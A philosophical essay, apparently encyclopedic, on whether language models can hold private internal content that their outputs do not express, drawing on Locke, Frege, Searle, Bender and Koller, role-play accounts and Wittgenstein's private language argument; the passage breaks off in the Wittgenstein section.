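# Can artificial systems hold private internal content that their outputs do not express?

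## Ideas, expressions and the inside of a language model

Philosophers of mind and language distinguish thoughts from the words that express them, which allows for thoughts that are never expressed. It became a pressing question whether this distinction also applies to artificial systems with the arrival of large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, because they produce fluent text and researchers can inspect the numbers they compute while producing it. Some philosophers doubt that those numbers are about anything. Others think they are, but disagree about whether the content belongs to the machine or only to the people who interpret it, how long it lasts, and from whom, if anyone, it is hidden.

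A parlour game raises most of these questions. Anna's friend asks her to think of a word and keep it to herself. She settles on "lantern" and says "Got one." A chatbot given the same request will usually reply in much the same way. Anna's friend assumes that there is a word, that Anna knows it, and that she could name it five minutes later. None of these assumptions is obviously true of the chatbot. It may have produced "Got one" because people reply that way to such requests, with no word fixed until the user asks for it.

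### Words as signs of ideas

The English philosopher John Locke gave the classic account of Anna's side of the game in 1689. In *An Essay Concerning Humane Understanding, Volume 2*, Locke (2004, electronic edition) starts by observing that a person's thoughts are all "within his own breast, invisible and hidden from others". People must communicate these thoughts to enjoy the advantages of society, so they need outward signs for them. Articulate sounds suit the purpose because people can make them quickly and in great variety. Locke argues that the tie between a sound and an idea is arbitrary, because if it were natural, all of humanity would speak one language. Speakers use the signs to share their ideas with others and to record their own thoughts so they can remember them.

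On this account, a word primarily stands for an idea in the mind of the person who uses it. Locke gives the example of gold. A child who has noticed only its shining yellow colour uses "gold" for that colour, and will call the same colour in a peacock's tail gold. Someone more observant adds great weight to the idea, another person adds that gold melts, and another that it can be hammered into shape. They all use the word "gold", but each can mean only their own idea by it.

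A word therefore depends on an idea that comes before it. A sound with no idea behind it is "insignificant noise", however well formed. Locke thinks people make such noise quite often, because they learn many words before they have the ideas and then say some of them out of habit, as parrots do. A follower of Locke would conclude that a chatbot's words have meaning only if it has ideas for them to signify, and that its fluency doesn't show whether it does.

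Locke's account has weak points. The philosopher Paul Guyer, quoted in Hauptli's *Locke's Essay Concerning Human Understanding* (2015), is willing to suppose that meaningful speech requires ideas, but points out that we are not normally talking about them. Someone who says that gold is heavy is talking about a metal. Locke knew that people take their words to stand for things, but he called this a perversion of the use of words, which makes his theory harder to accept. It is also unclear what the child and the goldsmith have in common when they agree, if each means their own idea. Locke says that speakers merely suppose their ideas match and seldom check. He adds that even the emperor Augustus admitted he could not make a new Latin word, since he had no power to decide which idea a sound would stand for when his subjects used it.

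### Frege's idea, thought and sentence

The German logician Gottlob Frege distinguished two things that Locke's word "idea" covers. In *Der Gedanke* ("The Thought"), Frege (1918) reserves "idea" (*Vorstellung*) for sense impressions, sensations, moods, wishes and the products of imagination. He argues that nobody can see or touch an idea, and that people have ideas as part of what is in their consciousness. Each idea needs a bearer, as a pain needs someone who feels it, and it can have only one. Frege imagines a walk with a colour-blind companion who cannot pick out a strawberry among its leaves. He calls the question of whether the companion sees the leaf as red or the berry as green unanswerable and, strictly, senseless, because a comparison would require both people's impressions to be in one consciousness.

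Frege argues that a thought (*Gedanke*), which is the sense of a sentence and the thing that can be true or false, cannot be an idea. If Pythagoras' theorem were an idea, each person would have their own theorem, and there would be no science on which several people could work. Two people who disagreed would be like two people disputing whether a hundred-mark note is genuine when each means the note in his own pocket. Since people do contradict one another, thoughts must be available to more than one mind. Frege concludes that thoughts belong to a "third realm", separate from both physical things and ideas. They need no bearer, and the theorem was true before anyone discovered it, so thinkers grasp thoughts and do not make them. Theories that treat ideas as human creations disagree with this last claim.

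A sentence puts a thought into a form that we can perceive, which makes the thought easier to grasp. The University of Notre Dame's *Frege on sense and reference* reproduces an analogy from elsewhere in Frege's work that helps to distinguish the levels. Several people look at the Moon through one telescope. The Moon corresponds to the object that a name refers to. The image inside the telescope corresponds to the sense. It shows the Moon from only one side, but anyone who looks in can use it. The image on each observer's retina corresponds to the idea, and each observer has a separate one.

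Frege also distinguishes grasping a thought, judging it to be true, and asserting it, which makes the judgement known. Anna can grasp the thought that her word is "lantern" and judge it true without asserting anything. Conversely, an actor on stage speaks sentences that express thoughts without asserting them or lying. So a chatbot's "Got one" may express a thought, but it remains an open question whether anyone or anything has judged that thought to be true.

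Frege holds that people can share thoughts, with the exception of one kind. He says that everyone is given to himself in a special and original way in which he is given to nobody else. When Frege's character Dr Lauben thinks that he has been wounded, he probably thinks of himself in that way, and then only he can grasp the thought. To tell others that he has been wounded, he has to use "I" in a sense that they can grasp too, such as "the person who is speaking to you at this moment".

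Frege called the process by which a mind that exists in time grasps a timeless thought "perhaps the most mysterious of all". Rousse (2015), in *Demythologizing the Third Realm*, argues that people can grasp thoughts by being able to use and understand sentences. Rousse also sides with readers who deny that the third realm is a metaphysical claim. On their reading, Frege is describing the difference between asserting something, which others can contradict, and venting a feeling, which they cannot. Both readings preserve the distinction between idea, thought and sentence. But if Rousse is right, sentences do more than express thoughts that people already have, and a system trained only on sentences may be better placed to grasp thoughts than Locke's parrot.

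### Content, vehicle, type and token

Present-day philosophers of cognition usually describe this in terms of content and vehicle, which do not commit them to a third realm. In *How to Think about Mental Content*, Egan defines a vehicle as a physical state or structure that has causal powers and produces behaviour. Its content is its meaning, or what it is about. *What the hell is a representation anyway* gives the example of a map, where the lines are the vehicle and the territory they represent is the content. It then applies the distinction to a network that classifies images, where the contents might include dog heads, curves or fur and the vehicles are features of the network itself.

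The same content can have very different physical vehicles, such as the ink of the written word "lantern", the sound of the spoken word and some pattern of activity in Anna's brain. The ink and the sound are also expressions, which are public signs that convey content to someone else, but the brain pattern is not. A language model has unexpressed content if some vehicle inside it carries content that its output so far does not state.

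The American philosopher C. S. Peirce distinguished types from tokens. The single word "the" may occur twenty times on a page. Peirce called the word a type and each occurrence a token. Liebesman's *Types and Tokens* extends the distinction to mental states: pain is a type, and each particular pain, in one person at one time, is a token of it. If Anna and her brother both think of "lantern", there are two token states of one type.

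The distinction guards against the weak argument that Anna's thought is private because nobody else can have that token thought. Nobody else can sneeze her token sneeze either, and a sneeze is not private. Frege makes a much stronger claim about ideas, that nobody could even establish that another person has an idea of the same kind. The two claims are easy to tell apart in a language model. Two copies of one program, given the same text, go through two token sequences of internal states, but an engineer can compare the sequences number by number.

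### How a language model produces text

A language model is a neural network, a large mathematical function with adjustable numbers in it, the weights. Training fixes the weights by changing them a little at a time so that the network gets better at its task. For language models the basic task, as Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, describe it, is to predict the next piece of a text from everything before it:

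P(tokenᵢ | token₁, token₂, …, tokenᵢ₋₁)

Given "To be or not to", the network might assign the highest probability to "be". Engineers use "token" to mean an entry in a fixed vocabulary of words and parts of words. In Peirce's terms, such an entry is a type, and each appearance of it in a text is a token.

A network trained on a vast body of text is good at continuing documents but poor at following instructions. Developers turn it into a chatbot by training it further, first on examples of requests and good responses, then on human rankings of its answers. The chatbot still produces its reply by continuing a text, which is now the conversation so far, with markers for where each speaker's turn begins.

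The dominant design is the transformer. It first swaps each token for a vector, a list of numbers that is at this point the same wherever the token occurs. The vector then goes through a stack of layers, and each layer changes it in the light of the context. A mechanism called attention brings in information from other positions in the text, weighted by relevance. In a model that writes text, attention at any position draws only on that position and earlier ones. A second block of computation then works on each position separately. Both add their results to the vector and do not replace it. If h is the vector at some position as it enters a layer, what leaves the layer is

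h + a + m

where a is the contribution of attention and m that of the second block. Engineers call this running total the residual stream. In Millière and Buckner's example, "The student chose the class because it was easy", attention lets the vector at "it" take up information from "class", so that by the later layers it carries more than the bare pronoun.

All the numbers the network computes in this way, including the residual stream, are called its activations. The activations depend on the text, while the weights stay the same across conversations. If there is a vehicle for "lantern" during the game, the activations are the first place to look for it, though the network could not use the word unless its weights also stored a good deal about lanterns.

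After the last layer, the network turns the vector at the final position into a score z for every entry in the vocabulary, and a standard formula turns the scores into probabilities:

p(v) = exp(z_v / T) / Σ_u exp(z_u / T)

Here v is one vocabulary entry, the sum runs over all entries u, and T is a setting called temperature; the lower it is, the more the top-scoring entries dominate. The software then samples (draws one token at random according to these probabilities), adds the token to the text and runs the network again for the next one. Suppose that, in the game, the user asks the chatbot for its word, and the probabilities are 0.4 for "lantern", 0.3 for "river" and less for everything else. The final vector then contains no settled choice, and a random draw outside the network determines the word. If the chatbot claimed to have had that word all along, the claim would be false.

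Attention uses two further vectors for every position at every layer, a key and a value, which the software normally stores and reuses for later tokens. A state that arises while the chatbot is producing "Got one" can therefore influence what it produces ten sentences later without ever appearing in the text. However, attention at a given layer draws only on what earlier positions had computed by that same layer, so a result from the last layer can get back to the first layer only as a sampled token. And since chance enters only at the sampling step, the software could discard the stored vectors and recompute them from the same text and weights, apart from small rounding differences. Storing them saves computation but adds no information beyond what the text and weights already determine.

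Many recent models also write a chain of thought, which is working text that comes before the answer. The network produces this text token by token, like any other, and it becomes part of the input for the answer. Chatbot services often hide the working from the user or show only a summary, so "output" can mean either everything the network writes or only what the user sees. A chatbot might write "lantern" in its hidden working and show the user only "Got one".

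The clearest rule is to count every sampled token as output, whether or not a user sees it. The hidden "lantern" is a word in a public language, and anyone with access to the log can read it. It resembles a note that Anna writes in a closed notebook to aid her own memory, which is the other use of words Locke describes. By this rule, the chatbot has expressed its word and the service has hidden it from the user. Unexpressed content is whatever the model has not stated in any sampled text, and if a model has any, it is in the activations or the weights.

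### Four senses of "private"

People call Anna's word private for several reasons, and some of them can hold when others don't. The simplest is that the word is unexpressed until she says "lantern" aloud or writes it down.

A word can also be private because outsiders have no practical way to find it out, which depends on who they are and what equipment they have. Once Anna has written "lantern" in her notebook, she has expressed the word, but it remains inaccessible to her friend while the notebook is shut. The chatbot's hidden working text is likewise inaccessible to the user, though the company's engineers can read it. A word present only in the activations is unexpressed and harder to find, but someone who can run the model may still be able to detect it by training a probe, a small classifier that predicts some fact from a network's activations.

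Privileged access means having a better way of knowing one's own state than any outsider has. Anna knows which word she chose without watching her own behaviour, whereas her friend has to ask her or rely on clues. Her way of knowing can be fallible, and it does not prevent others from finding out the word. If her friend had a scanner that could read the word from her brain, the word would no longer be inaccessible, but Anna would keep her privileged access as long as her own way of knowing remained better. For a chatbot, the corresponding question is whether its statements about its own states depend on those states in a way that gives it an advantage over an outsider who has the same text, or one who can see its activations.

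In the most demanding sense, content is private in principle if only one possible subject could ever have or know it. Ideas in Frege's sense are private in this way, and so is Dr Lauben's special thought about himself. Wittgenstein's argument against a language that only its speaker could understand targets this kind of privacy. Most of what passes through Anna's mind in the game is not private in principle. That her word is "lantern" is a thought in Frege's sense, and her friend can grasp the same thought by guessing it or being told. Only the way the word sounds in her head would be hers alone, if Frege is right about impressions. Her secret can therefore be unexpressed, inaccessible to everyone else in the room and known to her by privileged access without being private in principle.

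None of the four senses settles whether a system holds the content. Held content belongs to the system, and the system's own processing can use it. If Anna seals a slip of paper with "lantern" on it in an envelope, nobody outside can read the word, but it belongs to Anna and the envelope does nothing with it. A pattern in a network could be like the slip, in that an observer could recover "lantern" from it even though the network's later computation does not depend on it. Experimenters can help distinguish such a pattern from one that the network uses by changing the pattern directly and observing whether the network's behaviour changes. Even if the behaviour does change, philosophers would still disagree about whether the content belongs to the network, since many think that use is not enough.

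How long content lasts is a separate question from whether it is held privately. Anna may forget her word before her friend asks for it, but she still held it and kept it to herself. The slip in the envelope will last for years, though the envelope never held its content in the relevant sense. For the chatbot, much depends on what the service stores. Suppose the model sampled "lantern" in its hidden working, and the service deletes the working and the stored vectors before the user's next message. The remaining text contains only "Got one", and running it through the network again will not recover the result of the draw. If the chatbot then says "lantern" when the user asks, it has picked the word a second time.

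## Views on which a machine's internal states have no content of their own

Some philosophers and linguists think a chatbot in the lantern game has no word in mind, however long its activations last. In their view, those activations are about lanterns, or anything else, only in the sense that people can interpret them that way. Some think the machine lacks something that meaning requires, such as an intention to communicate or contact with the things that words refer to. Others think only a conscious subject can have content of its own.

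### The argument from communicative intentions

A communicative intention is an intention to get something across to an audience. Many philosophers, following Paul Grice, explain what words mean by what speakers intend their hearers to think as a result of recognising that very intention. Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, draw on this tradition to argue that chatbots produce no meaningful sentences at all:

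1. An expression has a literal meaning on a given occasion only if whoever produces it has suitable communicative intentions and related attitudes.
2. Language models have no such intentions or attitudes.
3. Therefore the outputs of language models have no literal meaning.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye begin their case that meaning requires intentions with ambiguous words. Sita sees something in a window, takes it for a flying mammal, and says "A bat is stuck in the window." Everyone else can see that it is a piece of sports equipment, so they take her to have said something true about sports equipment. Hattiangadi and Schoubye expect most people to judge that she said something false. If so, her intention helps to determine what "bat" means, even when her listeners have good reason to understand it differently. Pronouns can be ambiguous too, as in "Sita saw Maya from a distance. She was wearing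 her red glasses." Either woman could be wearing the glasses, and they could belong to either. If nobody intended one of these readings, there is no fact about which is correct.

They extend the conclusion to every word by pointing out that sounds and marks mean nothing in themselves and could belong to infinitely many possible languages. Convention settles what they mean in English, but a speaker still has to adopt one set of conventions. "There is something in the boot" may be about a car in British English but is about footwear in Canadian English. Speakers can't mean whatever they like, though. Sita cannot use "boot" for part of a car when she talks to Canadians in Toronto, because she has no reason to expect them to understand her.

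Hattiangadi and Schoubye reply that these attitudes can be implicit, so a child can have them without having the concept of a convention. A speaker's implicit beliefs about meaning are a system of concepts that correspond to expressions and model what those expressions contribute to the truth of sentences. An implicit intention is a connection from an internal representation to behaviour. If a thought containing Sita's concept of the flying mammal causes her to say "bat", she intends the mammal, even if she could not explain this.

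They give several reasons to think that language models lack even implicit attitudes. Before the network receives text, software splits it into tokens, which are frequent strings of characters that often don't match words or meaningful parts of words. The token "bat" gets the same number, and so the same vector, whether the writer meant the animal or the baseball bat. The same kind of network can process protein data or brain scans, so nothing about its vectors marks them as standing for words. Training rewards only the prediction of tokens, so any implicit beliefs in the model would be about which tokens tend to occur together. Finally, when someone asks Sita how to get from Jackson Heights to New York University, she remembers where the F train goes and chooses among wordings that all express that belief. A model instead samples from tokens that share no such content, and it may answer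 the same question inconsistently on different occasions.

The point about "bat" is true only of the network's first step, because the layers then change the vector to fit the surrounding words. *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language* (Stone and Stojnić, 2026) explains that training separates the two meanings of "racket" because the network predicts better if its vectors for the word move one way near "tennis" and "serve" and another way near "din" and "awful". The paper cites experiments in which models encoded fine-grained word senses. Suppose researchers found distinct internal states for the two kinds of bat, and swapping one for the other turned a continuation about caves into one about cricket. The model would then have a connection from an internal representation to behaviour, which is what Hattiangadi and Schoubye mean by an implicit intention.

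They could fall back on another of their claims, that any set of vectors is open to infinitely many interpretations. On this view, even perfectly separated states might not be about bats. No experiment on the network could refute that, but taken alone, the claim would also imply that Sita's thoughts might not be about bats, since the patterns of firing in her brain are open to infinitely many interpretations too. Hattiangadi and Schoubye would have to explain what ties her concepts to bats and why nothing similar could do the same for a network's states.

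Stone and Stojnić agree that chatbots probably lack communicative intentions, but for different reasons. Developers commonly train a chatbot to get high scores from a reward model, which estimates how much human raters would like a reply. A reward model is not guaranteed to consistently favour texts that convey a particular proposition. The raters are also different people from the user, so a high score does not depend on what the user comes to believe.

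Stone and Stojnić nevertheless deny that meaning requires such intentions, because people say meaningful things by accident. Suppose a quiz contestant means to say that cats belong to the family Felidae, but says "Rats belong to the family Felidae." The contestant loses the point because the sentence is false. A meaningless sentence could not be false, so the contestant said something meaningful without intending to use the word "rats".

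This slip seems to conflict with Sita's case, where her intention did appear to determine which word she uttered, but one account fits both. Stone and Stojnić hold that which word a speaker utters depends on which entry in the speaker's mental vocabulary produced the sound. The entry for the mammal produced Sita's "bat", and the entry for rats produced the contestant's "rats". If Stone and Stojnić are right, Sita's case shows only that something inside a speaker has to select the word. That requires less than an intention to communicate, and a network with separate states for separate word senses might meet the requirement.

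Whether a system's output has meaning is a separate question from whether its internal states have content. Stone and Stojnić hold that a chatbot's "Got one" can be a meaningful but false English sentence even though the chatbot has no mental states. Conversely, a dog may remember where it buried a bone without intending to tell anyone. The case against meaningful output therefore counts against content in a model's internal states only through the claim that its vectors carry no information about what words mean.

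### Borrowed meaning and conceptual roles

Mandelkern and Linzen, whose argument Hattiangadi and Schoubye discuss, think that a model's words can get their meaning from the people whose words it learned. In one example, Lucy has never heard of the mathematician Giuseppe Peano until she reads on an unreliable website that he proved the incompleteness of arithmetic. She repeats this to her teacher. Her claim is false, since Kurt Gödel proved incompleteness, but it is still about Peano. The name refers to him because she learned it from a community that uses it for him, not because of what she knows about him, since her only belief about him is wrong. Language models also learn from text in which "Peano" has this history of use, so their "Peano" should refer to him too.

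*Large language models and linguistic intentionality* (2024) offers a related defence based on two theories of language. Gareth Evans holds that a name's meaning depends partly on a practice shared in a community. Ruth Millikan explains the meaning of a linguistic item by its history of reproduction.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye answer that borrowing a meaning requires an intention to borrow it. They rely on an example from the philosopher Saul Kripke, in which someone hears the name "Napoleon" and gives it to a pet aardvark. That person got the name from the community but doesn't use it to refer to the emperor. Lucy differs because she acquired a concept of Peano from the website, and this concept explains how she uses the name. Mandelkern and Linzen allow that some such intention may be necessary, but it would have to be an undemanding one that many speakers could not put into words. They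 see no clear argument that models can't have it.

Cappelen and Dever think that reference requires no attitudes. They propose that a name in a system's output refers to the dominant causal source of the information that the system associates with it. Hattiangadi and Schoubye object that a model has a single vector for "Muhammad". If a famous boxer is its dominant source, the model will refer to the boxer even when it tells some other Muhammad his credit score. This objection again leaves out what the later layers do to the vector. Their better objection is that everything has causes, and most effects do not represent their causes. Anyone who relies on causal history has to explain why a vector represents its cause when most effects don't, and the obvious candidate is what the network does with the vector.

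Another reply starts from what a system does with its words. According to conceptual role semantics, an expression gets its meaning from its part in reasoning. Piantadosi and Hill apply this to language models. The easiest case is "and", whose role two rules describe:

from A and B, infer A & B

from A & B, infer A, and infer B

According to conceptual role theory, if a model's use of "and" follows the inference rules for conjunction, it means what people mean by "and". Hattiangadi and Schoubye reply that an electronic AND-gate has the same structure, with high and low voltage in place of true and false, but doesn't express the concept of conjunction. They argue that the rules define conjunction only if the sentences joined by "and" express propositions, and they think they have already shown that a model's sentences don't. A conceptual role theorist need not accept that sentences must express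 propositions before "and" can have its meaning. On the more ambitious versions of the theory, words and sentences get their meanings together from the whole pattern of use.

Lederman and Mahowald compare a language model to a photocopier, which has no intentions but still produces meaningful copies. They argue that a model's outputs derive meaning from its training text, partly because that text is meaningful and partly because the model is sensitive to intelligibility, meaning whether someone could understand an expression by the conventions of the language. Hattiangadi and Schoubye reply by imagining a community that speaks English*, a language with the same syntax as English but wildly different meanings. If its texts had the same statistics as English texts, a model trained on them would learn the same weights and produce the same outputs. Hattiangadi and Schoubye conclude that models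 are sensitive to the statistics of text and not to its intelligibility. But wildly different meanings would probably change the statistics. People who used "bat" to mean teapot would use the word in different sentences, unless teapots in their world behaved as bats do in ours. Text may leave some freedom in what words refer to, but much less than the example requires.

If chatbot output is meaningless, its usefulness needs explaining. Hattiangadi and Schoubye compare the output to a trail that an ant leaves in the sand and that happens to form an English sentence. A passer-by would read it automatically, in effect pretending that a competent speaker had written it. They call the meaning that readers supply in this way "ersatz meaning". Readers of a chatbot's answers choose the interpretation most likely to teach them something, and they often learn something true.

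### The octopus test

Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, argue that text by itself cannot teach a system what words mean. They define meaning as a relation

M ⊆ E × I

that pairs expressions with the communicative intents people can use them to evoke. These intents concern something outside language, such as a window that the speaker wants open. A second relation, C ⊆ E × S, pairs each expression with its standing meaning in a language such as English, which stays constant from one context to the next. A listener works back from the standing meaning to what the speaker wants. A system that encounters only the form of language, such as marks on a page or bytes in a file, has too little information to learn either relation.

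In Bender and Koller's thought experiment, two English speakers, A and B, live on separate islands and exchange messages through an undersea cable. A highly intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English and has never seen the islands, but it is very good at statistics and learns to predict B's replies. One day it cuts the cable and takes B's place. It handles small talk well. When A describes a coconut catapult she has invented, the octopus sends the kind of praise B used to send, and A may well accept it. Then a bear chases A, who has only some sticks and asks how to make a weapon. The octopus can't help her because it doesn't know what "bear" or "stick" refers to. Bender and Koller conclude that its earlier messages made sense only because A could make sense of them.

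The story no longer predicts how language models behave. Bender and Koller put the bear question to GPT-2, a language model of the time, and got the reply "You're not going to get away with this!", but present-day chatbots give usable advice. This does not refute their thesis, which applies only to systems trained solely to predict text. They allow that a system might learn some meaning from photographs paired with text. They say it might also learn some from unit tests in computer code, which specify what a program should return for a given input, if its developers equip it to recognise and interpret them. Developers now use human ratings, and often images, to train chatbots, so the thesis could be true and still apply to few of the systems people use.

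Bender and Koller accept that a network's internal representations capture similarities of meaning, but regard these as only a weak reflection of meaning itself, partly because such representations are not enough to build a coconut catapult. Their view would be harder to defend if researchers found that a network trained only on text solved a practical problem using internal states that tracked the layout of an unfamiliar situation. Bender and Koller could still object that the network would be unable to pick out a coconut from a row of objects. They also write that if programs trained without paired translations came to translate very accurately, it might follow that accurate translation does not require understanding. That may be so, but if every success is taken to show that the task did not require understanding, no success can count as evidence against the view.

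### The Chinese room

In *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, Searle (1980) directed the best-known argument of this kind at a program that answered questions about stories. In one story, a man is served a burnt hamburger and storms out of the restaurant without paying. When asked whether the man ate it, the program could answer that he did not, although the story doesn't say so. Supporters of what Searle called strong AI held that such a program literally understands the story.

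Searle imagines himself locked in a room with Chinese writing he cannot read and English rules for matching Chinese symbols by shape. People outside pass in questions in Chinese, and he follows the rules to pass back symbols that, unknown to him, are answers. With good enough rules, his answers are as good as a native speaker's, but he understands no Chinese. A computer running the same program has nothing that he lacks, so it understands nothing either. SIUE's *Searle*, a set of notes on the argument, gives it in steps. Programs are formal, minds have contents, and form is not sufficient for content because one formal system admits infinitely many interpretations. Therefore a program is not sufficient for a mind. Searle concludes that any content computers appear to have is only in the minds of the people who program and use them.

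The most common objection comes from functionalists, who hold that a mental state is defined by its causal role, meaning what brings it about and how it affects other states and behaviour. They say that Searle is only one part of a system that also includes the rules and the paper, and that the whole system understands Chinese. Searle answers that if he memorised the rules and worked outdoors, the whole system would be inside him and he still wouldn't understand Chinese. That inference is open to doubt, because people don't understand everything that goes on inside them. For example, the visual system calculates distances from small differences between the images in the two eyes, and hardly anyone could explain the calculation. Searle considers the possibility that a part of him understands Chinese when he does not, but replies that this part would know only that "squiggle squiggle" is followed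 by "squoggle squoggle", whereas the part that understands English knows that "hamburger" refers to hamburgers.

Another suggestion is to put the computer in a robot with a camera and limbs, so that its symbols have causes and effects in the world. Searle points out that some of the symbols reaching him in the room might come from a camera without his knowing it. He also argues that simulating the neurons of a Chinese speaker would not help, because he could do that by opening and closing valves in a system of water pipes, and neither he nor the pipes would understand Chinese.

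Searle denies that even a perfect simulation of a brain would understand, so no resemblance between a network and a brain could change his mind. He accepts that machines can think, because he regards brains as machines. He thinks understanding depends on the brain's physical causal powers, much as photosynthesis depends on a certain chemistry, but he gives no test for which other things have those powers. His account of the part that handles Chinese is easier to challenge. If a model keeps an internal record of who ate what in a story and uses it to answer questions, it contains more than information about which squiggle follows which, even if Searle is right that this is not understanding.

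### Content that needs a conscious subject

Philosophers call the aboutness of mental states intentionality. *Consciousness and Intentionality* (Mendelovici and Bourget, 2022) distinguishes it from phenomenal consciousness, which is what it is like to be in a state. In recent decades philosophers have widely assumed that the two are independent. Searle rejects this assumption. According to his connection principle, an unconscious state can have content of its own only if it could in principle become conscious.

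His argument for the principle starts from the fact that mental states represent things under particular aspects. Someone who has never heard of H₂O can want a glass of water without wanting a glass of H₂O, although the two are the same stuff. Searle thinks that no description of behaviour or neurons can fully capture this difference. But on his view, while a mental state is unconscious, it consists only of neurons and what they can do. It can therefore represent its object under one aspect rather than another only because it can cause a conscious thought that does so. Smith (1999), in *John Searle*, calls unconscious states on this view "derivatively mental".

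The principle works well enough for Anna when she is asleep, since she could wake up and think that lanterns give light, and so she still believes it. It has trouble with processes that never become conscious, such as those that work out the grammar of a sentence as a person hears it. Cognitive scientists explain these processes by attributing content to them, but Searle must say that they are brain activity with no mental content. Fodor and Lepore, in *What Is The Connection Principle?*, say that he argues only from being unable to think of anything except potential consciousness that would distinguish original content from an imitation. They report that cognitive scientists have generally found the argument unconvincing because theories it would rule out have succeeded. Block, in *Consciousness and accessibility*, doubts that many cognitive scientists care whether such processes count as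 mental. If an explanation in terms of represented grammar works, it works equally well whether or not the representation is called mental.

Other philosophers hold the phenomenal intentionality view, on which consciousness is the source of all content. On the most extreme version, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Phenomenal Intentionality*, only conscious states have content. Few philosophers accept this version, since people seem to believe and want many things they aren't currently thinking about, and it is unclear that they have enough conscious states to account for them all. More moderate versions allow unconscious states to derive their content from conscious ones. This helps explain how such beliefs have content, but it is less helpful for unconscious processing that has no obvious tie to experience. *Recent Progress on Explaining Intentionality* (2023) rejects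 the phenomenal view as a general account because so much intentionality is unconscious.

If a chatbot has no conscious states and could not have any, it has no unconscious content of its own under either view. An activation pattern for "lantern" could still derive content from the conscious people who interpret it, as a written word does, but that content would belong to them.

Functionalists reply that unconscious states in people show that content doesn't need consciousness. A listener's brain may select the animal meaning of "bat" before the listener is aware of it, and this affects how they understand the rest of the sentence. If that brain state has content because of what it does, a network state with the same role should have content too. The phenomenal theorist must find a relevant difference between the two. If the proposed difference is that the brain state could become conscious,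 a functionalist will say that this doesn't help explain how the listener understood the sentence.

Woodward, who defends the phenomenal side, replies that causal relations alone cannot make one thing be about another. If content depends only on roles within a system, it won't be determinate, and the AND-gate example raises the same worry. Functionalists can also appeal to causal relations with things outside the system, but Woodward thinks they then attribute the wrong contents to our states. Functionalists have the better account of unconscious processing, but they still need to answer Woodward's objection about determinacy.

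A phenomenal theorist can accept every interpretability result about what a state tracks and causes, yet deny that the state has content. Even evidence that information is widely available within a network would show at most that the network can use it, and would leave open whether the network has any experience. Findings about people challenge the view more. If the best explanations of human thought keep relying on content that could never become conscious, the theorist must either reject those explanations or reinterpret what they attribute to the brain.

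### The thoughts of a character

Murray Shanahan, a professor of cognitive robotics at Imperial College London, and his colleagues Kyle McDonell and Laria Reynolds proposed in *Role Play with Large Language Models* (2023) that a chatbot is best understood as playing a part. The underlying model can continue a text in the voice of almost anyone, and its training and instructions lead it to continue a conversation as a helpful assistant. At each point, many versions of that character are consistent with the conversation so far, and the model is not committed to any one of them. Each randomly sampled token rules some of them out. So when a chatbot is asked to think of an object for a guessing game, the model need not have settled on one before naming it.

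On this view, talk of a chatbot's hidden thoughts can naturally be understood as talk about a character, who could have unexpressed thoughts in the same sense that Hamlet does. It is true in the play that Hamlet intends to feign madness before he tells anyone, but no real person had that intention. Where neither the text nor its implications settle what Hamlet is thinking, there is no fact to discover.

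*Might text-davinci-003 have inner speech?* describes a conversation with a close relative of the original ChatGPT model. The researchers asked the model what it had last said to itself silently, and it answered, "What is the best way to solve this problem?" They also gave it tasks that people would do by talking to themselves. To find the last word of the second line of "Jingle Bells", for example, a person would silently recite "in a one-horse open" and then say "sleigh", but the model said "Bells". It correctly judged that "dog" rhymes with "log", but denied that "shorten" rhymes with the made-up word "lorten" and gave an explanation that made no sense. The researchers thought it extremely unlikely that any chatbot has inner speech, largely for reasons Shanahan had given, and the conversation did not change their minds.

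On the role-play view, the model's answer about silent speech is what an assistant with an inner life would say in the story. But its wrong answers don't show that nothing went on inside it, since people also fail at tasks they attempt in their heads. The researchers conclude that the system is basically an advanced autocomplete, but that describes the network's task and not how the network performs it, which they couldn't examine directly because they had no access to its activations.

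The role-play view is easier to test than Searle's or the phenomenal theorist's. If a character's unstated secret is as unsettled as what Hamlet ate for breakfast, researchers who rerun the conversation from the same point should often get a different secret, and no earlier internal state should determine which one. A state that fixed the secret in advance and influenced the character's later words would be hard to reconcile with the view. Its defenders could compare such a state to a novelist's notes about a character, which are real and affect what happens in the book. But they would then be conceding that the model contains something about the secret that it has not expressed, and the remaining dispute would be about whose thought it is.

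## Views on which content is public or fixed by interpretation

Searle and the phenomenal theorists think people have something behind their words that machines lack. Other philosophers think this is wrong about people. Ludwig Wittgenstein argued that no word could get its meaning from something that only its speaker could ever know. Daniel Dennett and Donald Davidson later argued that people believe whatever a well-informed interpreter would conclude they believe from their behaviour, including how they would behave in other circumstances. On these views, Anna can keep her word secret only because she could also reveal it.

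### The sensation diary

Wittgenstein's private language argument, found mostly between sections 243 and 271 of *Philosophical Investigations*, concerns a language whose words refer to the speaker's own immediate sensations, so that nobody else could understand it. Law (2025) points out in *A Short Introduction to Wittgenstein's Private Language Argument* that Locke seems to think everyone speaks such a language, since he holds that words stand for ideas hidden from other people. Frege's private ideas would also be a natural subject for such a language.

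Wittgenstein imagines keeping a diary about a recurring sensation and writing "S" on each day that it occurs. The argument then goes roughly as follows:

1. The diarist cannot define "S" in ordinary words, because other people could then understand it.
2. The diarist must therefore define it by concentrating on the sensation while writing the sign, which is a kind of inward pointing.
3. A definition has to establish a way of using the sign on later occasions.
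4. On those occasions, there must be a difference between using "S" correctly and only seeming to.
5. The inward pointing does not supply this difference, so "whatever is going to seem right to me is right".
6. A sign that has no correct or incorrect use has no meaning.

Most of the dispute is about the fifth step. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Private Language* considers two things that the diarist might mean by "S" the second time. One is the sort of sensation that the diarist is having now. The sensation would then determine both what the entry means and whether it is true, so the entry could not be false and would record nothing. The other is the sort of sensation that the diarist named before. People often remember what they meant by a word, but there must have been something definite to remember, and a later feeling of remembering cannot create it. Wittgenstein compares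 the diarist to someone who buys several copies of the morning paper to make sure that its reports are true.

Many early readers took the argument to be that memory is unreliable. Critics replied that people can also misremember the meanings of public words, so the argument would rule out ordinary language too. On the encyclopedia's reading, even a perfect memory would not help the diarist, because the original ceremony may not have fixed any meaning to remember. In Law's example, someone who points at a pencil and says the made-up word "tove" might mean pencil, yellow, wooden object or thing that weighs less than 500 grams. Speakers of a public language can make clear that they are naming a colour or a tool. The diarist is supposed to be starting a language from nothing, so cannot rely even on the category of sensations.

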